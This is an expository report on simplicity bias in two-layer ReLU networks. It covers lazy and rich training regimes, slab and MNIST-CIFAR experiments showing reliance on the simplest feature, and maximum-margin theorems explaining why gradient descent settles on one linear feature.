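# Simplicity bias and rich feature learning in two-layer ReLU networks trained on mixture data

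## What does it mean for a two-layer network to learn a feature?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural-network training to favour patterns that a simple rule, typically a linear one, can use. It matters because most classification problems can be solved in more than one way. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on colour alone is right about most animals but wrong about polar bears, while a more complicated rule based on shape is almost always right. Colour and shape are both features, meaning patterns or directions in the input that help predict the label. Researchers disagree about which of the available features a trained network uses. Much of the debate concerns a model simple enough for proofs, a network with one hidden layer trained on a few clusters of points.

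### The network and how it trains

The input x is a list of d numbers and the label y is either +1 or −1. The network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x)

and its prediction is the sign of f(x). Each term in the sum is one hidden neuron. The dot product wⱼ·x measures how far the input lies along the neuron's incoming weight vector wⱼ. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. The outer weight aⱼ then counts the result for class +1 or against it. The wⱼ and the aⱼ make two layers of weights, although some authors write "one-hidden-layer" for the same network. Many proofs fix the outer weights and train only the wⱼ.

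Doubling the length of wⱼ doubles the neuron's output but doesn't change which inputs activate it. Those depend only on the neuron direction, which is wⱼ scaled to length one, so describing what a neuron has learned mostly means describing its direction.

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For two classes, this is usually the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), averaged over the training examples. For a single example, the loss is 0.69 when f(x) = 0, 0.13 when f(x) has size 2 and the correct sign, and 2.13 when it has size 2 and the wrong sign. Because the loss never reaches zero, the weights can keep growing forever on data that the network can classify perfectly, so theorems in this area tend to describe the directions that neurons approach rather than a final set of weights.

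Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With step size η, a hidden neuron changes by

η × average of [ aⱼ y x / (1 + e^(y f(x))) ]

where only examples with wⱼ·x > 0 contribute to the average. So an example that switches the neuron on adds a multiple of itself to wⱼ if its label agrees in sign with aⱼ, and subtracts one otherwise. Badly classified examples have the largest multiples. Examples that leave the neuron off have no effect on it at all.

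Two variants of gradient descent are common. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradient over a random batch of examples at each step. Gradient flow is the limit as the steps shrink to zero, where the weights follow a smooth path described by a differential equation. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses gradient flow to approximate both gradient descent and SGD when the steps are small, as do most of the proofs.

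### One neuron on two clusters

A Gaussian mixture is data from several bell-shaped clusters, each with a centre and a label. *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues, 2021) studies a version where each example comes from picking a label at random, then one of that label's clusters, then a point scattered around that cluster's centre. The smallest case has one cluster per class. For example, class +1 could be centred at (2, 0) and class −1 at (−2, 0), with noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate.

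A neuron's direction acts as a feature in that it determines how well the neuron's output predicts the label. Only the first coordinate carries any information about the label. A neuron of length one pointing along (1, 0) has an average output of about 2.01 on class +1 and 0.01 on class −1, so its output nearly determines the label. A neuron pointing along (0, 1) averages 0.40 on both classes, and its output doesn't help predict the label. At (0.6, 0.8) the averages are 1.26 and 0.06, so the neuron still helps, but less.

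Adding a second neuron that points along (−1, 0) and has outer weight −1 makes the network compute ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), which equals x₁. A network with a thousand neurons, each pointing along (1, 0) with outer weight 1 or along (−1, 0) with outer weight −1, also has a single straight boundary at x₁ = 0. A ReLU network can therefore still learn a linear rule.

That straight boundary classifies points by the sign of x₁, which for these two clusters is the Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule with the lowest possible error for a known data distribution. It is still wrong 2.3% of the time because the tails of the clusters overlap. Data are linearly separable when a hyperplane (in two dimensions, a line) divides the classes without error. A finite sample from a Gaussian mixture may be separable, although the mixture itself never is. If the noise is 0.5 instead of 1, the error falls to about 3 in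 100,000, and a training set of a thousand points will usually be separable.

With more clusters, the optimal boundary can bend, and a linear rule is then less accurate than the optimal one. A network of the form above has no constant terms, so its boundary must pass through the origin. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) position their clusters so that the optimal boundary also passes through the origin.

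### Lazy and rich training

The size of the initial weights strongly affects whether neurons turn at all, and we can see why from a single step of gradient descent. In a simplified example, each cluster is a single point at its centre. One neuron points along (0.6, 0.8) and has outer weight +1. A second neuron has the same incoming weights but outer weight −1, so f(x) = 0 everywhere at the start. With η = 0.1, the formula above adds (0.05, 0) to the first neuron's incoming weights and subtracts it from the second's.

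If the neurons start with length 0.01, the first moves from (0.006, 0.008) to (0.056, 0.008), and its angle to the horizontal axis falls from 53 degrees to 8. Its twin turns to point almost exactly the opposite way. If they instead start with length 10, the first moves from (6, 8) to (6.05, 8) and turns by only about a quarter of a degree. The loss falls from 0.693 to roughly 0.645 in both cases. With enough neurons in enough random directions, these tiny movements can add up to a perfect fit of the training data without any neuron changing direction much.

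Chizat and colleagues gave the name lazy training to the regime in which the first-layer weights barely move and the network behaves like its first-order approximation around the initial weights. That approximation is linear in the weights, though still nonlinear in the input x, so training is equivalent to a kernel method, which fits a linear rule on fixed features determined by the random initial weights. In the rich regime, the first-layer weights move substantially and adapt to the data.

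Chizat and colleagues trained a 20-neuron ReLU network on 15 points whose target values came from a "teacher" network with three neurons. Small and large initial weights both brought the training loss close to zero, but the neurons aligned with the teacher's three directions only when the initial weights were small. With 100-dimensional inputs, the error on new data grew with the size of the initial weights. They also forced image-recognition networks into the lazy regime on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and test accuracy for one of them (VGG-11) fell from 89.7% to 61.7%. Some of that drop is probably due to a failure to fit the training data, since the lazy version reached only 61.0% accuracy on the training images.

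Several papers have since described the scale as a way to adjust training between lazy and rich. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar et al., 2020) works out the transition in detail for simple linear networks and observes it in nonlinear ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) reproduces it by multiplying the output of one 200-neuron network by a constant, with rich training at 0.1 and lazy training at 30. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) shows that requiring a very wide network to train well leaves one degree of freedom in the choice of learning rates and initial weights, which controls how rich the training is.

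The relative sizes of the two layers' initial weights also matter. The change in wⱼ is proportional to aⱼ, so a neuron with a large outer weight and small incoming weights changes direction quickly, while one with the opposite imbalance does so slowly. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) found in *Get rich quick* that even at a small overall scale, networks aligned closely with the teacher's directions when their outer weights were relatively large and did not align at all when those weights were relatively small. The rule that small initial weights give the rich regime works well when the two layers start out roughly balanced.

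### Two meanings of "rich"

The word "rich" has a second use in this literature. Vasudeva and colleagues use it to mean that a network has learned several distinct predictive features, including nonlinear ones. In this report, "rich feature learning" always has that meaning, and "rich regime" refers only to training in which the weights move.

A network in the rich regime can still learn only one simple feature. In the small-weight example above, the neurons rotate a long way but all end up on the same horizontal axis. If anything, the rich regime encourages this. Kunin and colleagues point to earlier work on two-layer ReLU networks with small initial weights, in which the neurons gathered along a few directions determined by the training data, however many neurons there were. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that, for a family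 of separable datasets, rich-regime training ends with a network that depends on only one linear feature.

Moving weights do not guarantee useful features either. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits after writing the correct label into the first ten pixels of each training image. In the test images, those pixels held random labels. When they trained all the layers, training was rich, but the network used the ten pixels and did badly on the test. When they trained only the last layer, leaving the hidden features unchanged, the network used the whole image and did better. They also trained a standard image network on completely shuffled labels. By their measure, where 0 is richest, training was nearly as rich as with true labels (0.034 against 0.031), but test accuracy was 9.5%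 against 95.0%.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, distinguish the strength of feature learning from the quality of the features. Strength is how far the hidden representation moves, and quality is how much the features improve predictions on new data beyond what the matching kernel method achieves. They found that existing definitions mostly measure strength. Simon and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how to define feature learning and agree only that, at a minimum, the hidden neurons' outputs on a given input must change during training.

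### Three meanings of "simple"

"Simple" also has several meanings. For Shah and colleagues, a feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best accuracy possible from it. Morwani and colleagues call a trained network simple when its output depends only on a low-dimensional projection of the input, even though the discarded part would have been enough to classify accurately. For Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, the simple part of what a network learns is the part it learns early.

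These often coincide, since a linear feature needs one straight piece, takes up one dimension and tends to be learned first. But they can also differ. If classes alternate in bands along a single coordinate, as in the slab datasets of Shah and colleagues, a network that uses only that coordinate depends on a one-dimensional projection, but its boundary needs several pieces. A network that learns one feature early may also have learned others by the end of training.

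### One feature, several, or a blend

If the two cluster centres move to (2, 1) and (−2, −1) and the noise stays at 1, both coordinates predict the label, the first better than the second. A network could point every neuron along the first coordinate, for an error of 2.3%, or it could devote some neurons to each coordinate. It could also point every neuron along the line between the centres, so that each neuron mixes the two coordinates in a fixed ratio. This last option is Bayes-optimal here, with an error of 1.3%.

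A network with separate neurons for each coordinate could match that error by weighting them suitably, so accuracy on this data would not distinguish the two networks. If the second coordinate later stops predicting the label, retraining just the last layer can remove it from the network with separate neurons, but not from one where every neuron contains the same blend of the two coordinates.

Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes gradient training produces. Shah and colleagues hold that a network can rely exclusively on the simplest feature and be unaffected by the others. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly argues that minimising the loss rewards finding features that solve the task, but that the dynamics of training lead only to a minimal set of them. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, the network first learns something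 close to the best linear classifier, then keeps it while adding more complex parts. Vasudeva and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on the optimizer. On their clustered data, gradient descent learns one linear feature, while Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, learns several. They add that simplicity bias can sometimes improve accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data.

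Clustered data suits this question because the experimenter chooses the features, knows the Bayes-optimal boundary and can compare it with the learned one, whereas nobody can list all the features in a photograph. The mathematics is also easier. Refinetti and colleagues show that when the input dimension is very large and there are few hidden neurons, the error depends on the thousands of incoming weights only through a handful of numbers, chiefly the overlap of each neuron with each cluster centre and of the neurons with one another. A closed set of differential equations describes how these numbers change during training. Two layers are the fewest that allow a network to learn hidden features. One reason Morwani and colleagues give for stopping at two is that the training dynamics of very wide two-layer networks are well characterised, while those of deeper networks are not.

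These results rely on idealised assumptions. Morwani and colleagues assume infinitely many neurons. Vasudeva and colleagues allow any number, but their main theorems assume unlimited data, fixed outer weights and a loss that is linear in f(x). They then check by experiment that the difference between the optimizers persists with finite samples and the logistic loss.

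## Do networks use only the simplest feature, or just learn it first?

There is good evidence that networks learn simple features first. A network that at first tells swans from bears by colour, for example, may later learn to use shape as well. Extreme simplicity bias is the stronger claim that, even after training, the network relies only on the simplest feature and does not respond to other predictive features.

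### Linear first, then more complex

To test the claim about order, Nakkiran and colleagues needed to measure how much of a network's success a linear classifier explains. Comparing accuracies would not do, since two classifiers can each be right 80% of the time on different examples. They used mutual information instead. I(F;Y) is the amount by which knowing the network's prediction F reduces uncertainty about the label Y, and I(F;Y|L) is the same quantity for someone who already knows the linear classifier's prediction L. The difference,

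μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L),

is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains.

In three image tasks and a synthetic one, μ stayed close to I(F;Y) until the network had roughly matched the best linear classifier. When the task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance at the end of this early phase, while a random classifier that was equally informative about the label would have explained only 31%. μ then levelled off and did not shrink, even when training continued until the network fitted every training example, so the network kept what it had in common with the linear classifier and added to it.

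Nakkiran and colleagues then replaced the linear classifier with small convolutional networks and found similar but less distinct phases. A 6-layer network explained 72% of an 18-layer network's performance at the corresponding point, compared with 40% for a random classifier. They note that the early network's decision boundary need not be straight, even though its predictions agree with those of a linear classifier on most of the data.

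In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) describe the order of learning in terms of the data rather than the learned function. They conjecture that networks first use the class means, then the covariances (how the coordinates vary together within a class), and only later the higher-order statistics. For a single neuron, they derive these stages from gradient flow. The lowest-order terms push the weights along m, the difference between the class means. The next terms turn the weights towards Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is the within-class covariance. Later terms involve fourth-order statistics.

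Suppose the class centres are at (2, 1) and (−2, −1), with noise of standard deviation 1 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second. The difference between the means points along (2, 1), so the early rule depends mostly on the first coordinate and is wrong 0.8% of the time. Allowing for the covariance turns the weights towards (2, 4) and reduces the error to 0.2%. The boundary is straight throughout, so the later rule is no more complex than the early one, though it uses more information about the data.

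To test the idea on images, Refinetti and colleagues trained copies of an 18-layer network on imitations of CIFAR-10 and measured their accuracy on the real test images. The simplest imitation replaced each class with a Gaussian that had the same mean and covariance. For about the first 50 steps, a network trained on this imitation was as accurate as one trained on the real images. Networks trained on two more realistic imitations, made by image-generating models, kept up for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

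Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review the work that followed. Belrose and colleagues (2024) found that the loss on data with only the simpler statistics first falls, then rises as the network comes to depend on more complex ones. This U-shaped curve fits the account above. In language models, predictions first correlate with the frequencies of single words, then with those of pairs, then triples. Biderman and colleagues also suggest that training may favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that simple patterns happen to be common in the data people collect.

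Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the "leap" of a target function, roughly the largest number of new input coordinates that a network must learn at once. With inputs of ±1, the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each term adds one coordinate to those before it. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3, because no single coordinate or pair carries any information about its value. They conjecture that training time grows roughly as the input dimension d raised to the leap, or as d² if the leap is smaller than 2. For two-layer networks, they prove a version of this for a class of functions on Gaussian data, under technical assumptions about how SGD runs, and show that the network learns the relevant coordinates in sequence.

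In this theorem the target depends on all the relevant coordinates, so a network that learned only the first would fit badly. A network that learned only a linear rule would also fit the CIFAR-10 tasks badly, since no linear rule is very accurate on them. None of this evidence covers the case where one simple feature is enough to fit the data.

### When one feature is enough

The logistic loss may keep a network from learning other features when a simple one already classifies every example correctly. Each example contributes less to the gradient once the network classifies it well, so the updates that would have taught the network the other features shrink too.

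Shah and colleagues built datasets to test this, using three kinds of one-dimensional block:

- In a linear block, class +1 lies between 0.1 and 1 and class −1 between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them.
- A noisy linear block is the same, except that a fraction p of the examples falls between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of label. No rule based on this coordinate can exceed an accuracy of 1 − p/2.
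- In a k-slab block, the classes alternate in k separate bands. A 3-slab block has class −1 in the middle and class +1 on both sides. Perfect accuracy takes k − 1 linear pieces, so a block with more slabs counts as more complex.

Each coordinate of a synthetic dataset is one of these blocks, and the standard datasets have 50 coordinates. LMS-5 has one linear block and 49 5-slab blocks. MS-(5,7) has one 5-slab block and 49 7-slab blocks, so even its simplest feature is nonlinear. Shah and colleagues rotate the synthetic data at random so that the features do not line up with individual inputs. In MNIST-CIFAR, the image version, each picture is an MNIST handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck.

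The experiments test which features a trained network uses by randomising one set of features at a time. For example, one test replaces the digit in each test image with the digit from a randomly chosen image, leaving the photograph and the label unchanged. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depended on the digit, and if randomising the photograph changes nothing, the network did not use the photograph. The results are mostly reported as AUC, which is 1 when the network's outputs rank every positive example above every negative one and about 0.5 when the ranking is no better than chance.

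| Dataset | Simplest feature | Other features | AUC with simplest feature randomised | AUC with the others randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | 1 linear block | 49 5-slab blocks | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | 1 5-slab block | 49 7-slab blocks | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The synthetic experiments used fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the image experiments used four standard architectures, including ResNet50. Randomising the complex features left the distribution of the raw outputs essentially unchanged, so the networks gave the same answers with about the same confidence.

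The networks could learn the complex features. Without the linear block, the same networks reached 100% accuracy from the slabs with the same number of examples, and GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the photographs alone. Even when complex blocks outnumbered the linear block 249 to one, a 2,000-neuron network used only the linear block.

### A proof for a linear feature and a slab

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for two-layer ReLU networks. In their dataset, the first coordinate equals the label. The second is a 3-slab reduced to three points. It is 0 for class −1, and +1 or −1 with equal probability for class +1. Either of these coordinates alone determines the label. The other d − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise.

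The network has k hidden neurons with outer weights fixed at ±1/√k, and its incoming weights start out random and very small. The theorem requires an input dimension d that is large compared with √k log k, and at least on the order of d² examples. Training minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), using large batches and a number of steps that does not grow with d. After training, with high probability, the test error is close to zero and every neuron's weight on the linear coordinate has size about 2/√k. Each neuron's weight on the slab coordinate is smaller by a factor of at least roughly √d and barely changes during training.

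This happens because the pushes on the slab weight cancel. For a neuron with a positive outer weight, each active example pushes the linear weight by y x₁, which is always 1, so all the pushes are in the same direction. The push on the slab weight is y x₂, which is 0 for class −1 and equally often +1 and −1 for class +1. These pushes cancel unless the neuron is active more often for one sign of x₂ than for the other, and a small slab weight produces only a slight imbalance.

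The gradient formulas in the proof show that the simple feature's early lead makes the complex one harder to learn. Suppose the neuron's noise weights have a combined length of 1, its slab weight is 0.1 and its linear weight is still 0. The linear weight then grows about 25 times as fast as the slab weight. By the time the linear weight reaches 3, it is growing about 2,000 times as fast, because the first coordinate almost completely determines whether the neuron is on.

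The theorem proves near-exclusive reliance on the simplest feature, but only for a short period of training, while every example still has some loss. By the end of that period, y f(x) is close to 1 for nearly all examples, and the hinge loss has no gradient past 1. With the logistic loss, training would continue, and the theorem does not cover what happens then.

### When the simplest feature is less accurate

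If networks ignore complex features only because the simple one leaves no errors to correct, adding noise to the simple feature should make them learn the complex ones. Shah and colleagues tested this with a noisy linear block (p = 0.1) and 49 noiseless 7-slab blocks. The linear block allows at most 95% accuracy, while any one of the 7-slab blocks allows 100%.

The networks, with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 neurons, classified between 94.0% and 94.9% of the test examples correctly, after a search over 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each network, with up to 10 million updates. Randomising the linear coordinate reduced their accuracy to about 50%. The same networks reached nearly 100% when trained without the linear coordinate. In this case, simplicity bias lowers accuracy by about five percentage points on new data from the same distribution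 as the training data.

Fading gradients can't be the whole explanation here. The linear feature gives the wrong answer for about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples, and those examples would have kept changing the weights. But training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, above the 95% that the linear feature alone allows, so the networks must have memorised most of the exceptions, which was apparently easier than learning a slab.

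Ensembling, one of two common remedies that also failed, averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, which helps when they make different mistakes. With p = 0.5 and a deliberately small training set, single networks and ensembles of three, five and ten all scored 75%, because all the members relied on the same noisy feature and misclassified the same examples. But when all the features were equally simple 5-slabs, different networks relied on different slabs, and ensembles of ten improved accuracy by roughly 20%.

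Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, did little better. Shah and colleagues combined ten 5-slab blocks, which had narrow gaps between the classes, with ten 7-slab blocks, which had wide gaps. A classifier using all 20 blocks could withstand alterations of up to 0.62, and one using only the 5-slab blocks could withstand up to 0.30. Networks with 1,000 neurons per layer learned to withstand alterations of up to 0.25 using the 5-slab blocks alone. At 0.30 and above, training failed and accuracy was 50%.

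The experiments on synthetic data used three optimizers: SGD, Adam and RMSProp. With each optimizer and each of four activation functions, randomising the simplest feature gave an AUC between 0.495 and 0.502. Dropout, weight decay and scaling the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10 made no difference on the slab data either. The MNIST-CIFAR networks were all trained using SGD with momentum, so those results don't show how Adam behaves on images.

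The starting point mattered in one experiment, where a network began from weights that already solved the task with 7-slabs. Training it on data with a linear block added the linear feature and reduced but did not eliminate its reliance on the slabs. So a network can use both features at once, at least if it learns the complex one first.

### Present in the hidden layer, or used by the output

Randomising a feature shows whether the output uses it, but not whether the hidden layer contains it. Suppose a two-layer network computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), which equals x₁, and has two more neurons with input weights (0, 1) and (0, −1) and output weights of zero. Its output doesn't depend on x₂, but the hidden layer still computes ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), which add up to |x₂|. A new last layer with a constant term could compute |x₂| − 0.5, which separates the middle of the three-point slab from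 both sides.

Retraining the last layer can reveal whether the hidden layer contains a complex feature that the network does not use. The incoming weights stay frozen, and only the outer weights are retrained, on examples where the simple feature no longer predicts the label. For MNIST-CIFAR, this means shuffling the digits among the images so that the new last layer cannot rely on the digit again. Decoded accuracy is the retrained network's accuracy on new examples of this kind. If it is high although the original network scored 50% on the same examples, the hidden layer contained the complex feature but the original last layer did not use it. If it is near 50%, the hidden layer does not contain the feature in a form that a last layer can use.

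A feature can be decoded from a trained network with high accuracy even if training did not put it there. A large hidden layer with random weights preserves a lot of information about its input, and Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which some task-relevant features could already be decoded from untrained networks. It is therefore useful to compare the trained network's decoding accuracy with that of the same network before training.

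In the theorem above, the network doesn't use the slab, and its hidden layer largely fails to represent it. The first coordinate almost completely determines which neurons are on, so for each value of x₁ the hidden outputs are close to linear in the slab coordinate. A retrained last layer could therefore at best pick out one of the slab's two sides. For the image networks, the randomisation tests can't show whether the unused features are also missing from the hidden layers, because they measure only the output.

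### Later tests of exclusive reliance

Others have reproduced the MNIST-CIFAR result with ordinary training. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to about 48% when the digits were randomised but stayed above 99.8% when the photographs were. The paper's proposed regulariser made almost no difference.

David Yunis's thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, did get networks to use the photographs, but only by changing how they were trained. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network in repeated rounds, starting from new weights each time, with ordinary training in the first round. After each round, Yunis found the three input directions that each weight matrix amplified most, and removed them from the weights and their updates in all later rounds. The idea was that these directions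 hold the features the network has already learned, so blocking them should force it to find others.

To see what each network used, Yunis swapped either the digits or the photographs between the classes. Swapping is a harsher test than randomising, because a network that relies only on the digit should get every image wrong when the digits are swapped. After the first few rounds, swapping the digits caused nearly 100% error and swapping the photographs had no effect. In late rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors above 70%. Error on ordinary test images also rose, since the networks were losing access to the digits. In ordinary training, networks did not use the photographs even with Muon, a recent optimizer that gives relatively more weight to the less prominent directions in each update.

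So the thesis supports Shah and colleagues on ordinary training. It also shows that networks rely only on the simplest feature because of the training procedure, not because they can't represent the others. This fits the earlier result that networks can be trained successfully on the photographs alone.

Yunis also gives some evidence on whether the early-round networks represented the photographs without using them. A linear classifier trained on the middle layers of five of these networks could tell cars from trucks 65.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% for late-round networks. Both figures are well above the 50% expected by chance, so the early networks contained some information about the photographs that their outputs did not reflect. But the difference between early and late networks is small, with an uncertainty of 3.9 points on the late figure, and there is no untrained network for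 comparison. Yunis also warns that both figures are probably inflated because the classifier was so large.

Evidence that networks don't always rely only on the simplest feature comes from a different kind of data. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses features based on parity. Each feature is a string of d bits, half of which matter. It predicts one label if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1 and the other label if the number is even. Longer strings are harder to learn. Flipping some of the answers at random controls how well the feature predicts the label.

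In one experiment, the data had two such features. One had 8 bits and was right 85% of the time. The other varied from 6 to 12 bits in length and from 50% to 100% in accuracy. With 80,000 or more training examples, both a three-layer fully connected network and a transformer learned to use the more accurate feature in every case, even when it was longer. With less data, they did not always do so.

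Neither of those features is linear, but another of Paren's experiments is closer to the noisy linear block. It combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with one strong feature that was always right. Weak features of 2 bits were linear because only one bit mattered. With these and 8,000 training examples, both networks still learned strong features of up to 12 bits, where the label depends on the parity of six, but failed at 14 bits. When the weak features had 4 or 6 bits, both networks already struggled with strong features of 10 bits, even though they fitted the training data. More data helped the fully connected network in all these cases but often made the transformer worse.

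This is nearly the opposite of the 7-slabs result, where networks relied on a noisy linear feature and ignored 49 perfect ones. One likely reason is that the noisy linear block was right 95% of the time, while five independent features that are each right 60% of the time reach only 68% when combined by majority vote. Relying on the weak features therefore leaves many more errors to correct and exceptions to memorise. The noisy-linear networks were also trained with SGD, whereas Paren used only Adam and a close variant because SGD is known to do poorly on parity. Paren measured test accuracy without randomising the features separately, so the parity results show that the networks used the strong feature, but not whether they also used the weak ones.

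The 2020 claim is well supported when the simplest feature predicts every label. Three sets of experiments on MNIST-CIFAR support it for ordinary training, and the proof for the slab explains how a simple feature can crowd out a complex one. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because a less accurate simple feature crowds out a better one in some experiments but not in others. The 7-slab and parity experiments differ in noise level, optimizer and type of complex feature, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

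## Why does gradient descent rely on one linear feature when the classes are linearly separable?

The slab theorem describes only a short period of training. Morwani and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of datasets, later updates with the logistic loss do not teach the network the slab either, provided that training converges. Their theorem concerns the final state of a network with infinitely many hidden neurons.

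### Defining reliance without a list of features

Randomising a feature works only if we know what the features are, which we usually don't for photographs. Morwani and colleagues look instead for a few directions in the input space that settle the network's answer. P is the projection that keeps the part of an input along those directions, and P⊥ keeps everything else. A network f has low-dimensional simplicity bias if it meets three conditions:

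- The number of directions that P keeps is much smaller than the input dimension d.
- For two random inputs x and x′, the network gives the mixture Px + P⊥x′ the same label as x, except with a small probability ε₁.
- A new network that sees only P⊥x during training reaches nearly the same accuracy as f, within a small ε₂.

The requirement on the new network limits the definition to cases where f ignores something useful, which excludes networks that ignore only noise.

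The theorem applies to data whose coordinates are independent given the label. The first coordinate, x₁, is at least γ in class +1 and at most −γ in class −1, and it can come arbitrarily close to both limits. No other coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold, because each can be 0 in class −1 and either −1 or +1 in class +1. But at least one of them never takes the same value in both classes, so a nonlinear rule could classify perfectly without x₁. The theorem allows any number of these other coordinates, and it still holds if the whole dataset is rotated.

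### Why long training favours a large margin

The margin of a network on a dataset is the smallest value of y f(x) over all the examples, so it is set by the example that the network classifies least confidently. Suppose y f(x) is 5 for one example and 10 for another. By the gradient formula for the logistic loss, the first example pushes the weights about 150 times as hard. Doubling every weight in both layers, including the constant term b that each neuron now has inside the ReLU, multiplies the output by four. The two values become 20 and 40, and the ratio rises to nearly 500 million. As the weights grow, the updates depend almost entirely on the least confident examples, which suggests that training should eventually make the margin as large as possible for the size of the weights.

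Chizat and Bach (2020) proved a formal version of this idea in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*. They train both layers of an infinitely wide network by gradient flow, starting from neurons that cover every direction. If the distribution of neuron directions converges, the limiting network has the largest margin of any network with the same total squared weight. This is a strong result because the loss is not convex in the weights, so training could get stuck at a worse solution.

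They do not prove that the directions converge, and they give no bound on how long convergence would take. Their main proof works for the squared ReLU, which is smoother, but fails for the ordinary ReLU because of its kink. There they prove a weaker version, which needs an additional technical condition that they call "arguably too strong". Morwani and colleagues build on this weaker version.

### The two-neuron solution

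What remains is to find the maximum-margin network for the data above. Morwani and colleagues show that when γ ≥ 1 there is exactly one. Half of its neurons are copies of one neuron and half are copies of another, and together they compute

f(x) = [ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(1 − γx₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²)).

The denominator comes from giving each neuron's weights a combined length of one and averaging over the neurons. At x₁ = γ, the positive neuron contributes (γ² + 1) / (4√(1 + γ²)) = √(1 + γ²)/4. The opposite neuron receives 1 − γ², which is zero or negative when γ ≥ 1, so it outputs zero. With γ = 2, for example, it receives −3 and the network outputs 0.56. With γ = 0.5, the opposite neuron would receive 0.75 and cancel more than half of the positive neuron's 1.25. Smaller constant terms would then give a larger margin, so the formula would no longer be the solution.

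The output depends only on x₁, and its sign changes at x₁ = 0. Replacing all the other coordinates with those of a different example leaves the output unchanged, so P keeps one direction and ε₁ is zero. The other coordinates are enough for perfect accuracy, so ε₂ is also zero.

We can see why they don't help by looking at some of the hardest inputs. Because the coordinates are independent, any combination of their possible values can occur. Class +1 therefore includes inputs with x₁ at γ and every pattern of +1s and −1s in the other coordinates, and class −1 includes an input with x₁ at −γ and zeros elsewhere. The margin cannot exceed the average of y f(x) over these inputs, with the two classes weighted equally, and that average cannot exceed what the best single neuron would achieve.

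A neuron that uses only the other coordinates achieves at most 0.125, no matter how many it combines, because they share a fixed amount of weight. A neuron that uses only x₁ and its constant term can achieve √(1 + γ²)/4, which is at least 0.35 when γ ≥ 1. Moving some of its weight to the other coordinates lowers this value because their +1s and −1s largely cancel. The two-neuron network reaches the upper limit exactly.

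A network that uses only x₁ has a margin of at most γ/2, whereas one that uses only a three-point slab can have a margin of 0.1. So if γ is below 0.2 and the data include such a slab, the maximum-margin network must use more than the linear coordinate. Shah and colleagues note that their theorem still holds when the gap in the linear coordinate is much smaller than the gap in the slab. That theorem covers only early training, so both results can be true. A network could rely on a narrow linear feature for a long time and still learn to use the slab if it trained long enough to reach the maximum margin.

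The margin also depends only on which inputs can occur, not on how often they occur. A coordinate that was +1 for 99% of class +1 and −1 for the rest would be a very informative linear feature, but the limiting network would still not use it.

### Distance to the boundary and size of the output

Shah and colleagues describe the learned boundary as having a small margin, which is compatible with Chizat and Bach's theorem that the margin is as large as possible. Shah and colleagues use "margin" to mean the distance in input space between the data and the decision boundary, while Chizat and Bach use it to mean the network's output relative to the size of its weights.

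Suppose there are 50 coordinates, with x₁ = ±1 and a three-point slab in each of the other 49. The two-neuron network has its boundary at x₁ = 0, a distance of 1 from every example. Another network could use every coordinate by adding x₁ and a term 2|xᵢ| − 1 for each slab. Each of the 50 terms is +1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, so the sum is 50 or −50, and an input has to move about 3.6 before the sum changes sign. With more slabs, this distance grows in proportion to √d, as Shah and colleagues point out, while the distance for the two-neuron network stays at 1.

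Each slab vote, however, needs two neurons and a constant term, and uses much more weight than x₁ to produce the same output. If both networks have the same total squared weight, the voting network outputs 0.10 in the correct direction on each example, compared with 0.35 for the two-neuron network. Training that maximises the margin in Chizat and Bach's sense therefore selects the two-neuron network, even though it is easier to fool with small changes to the input.

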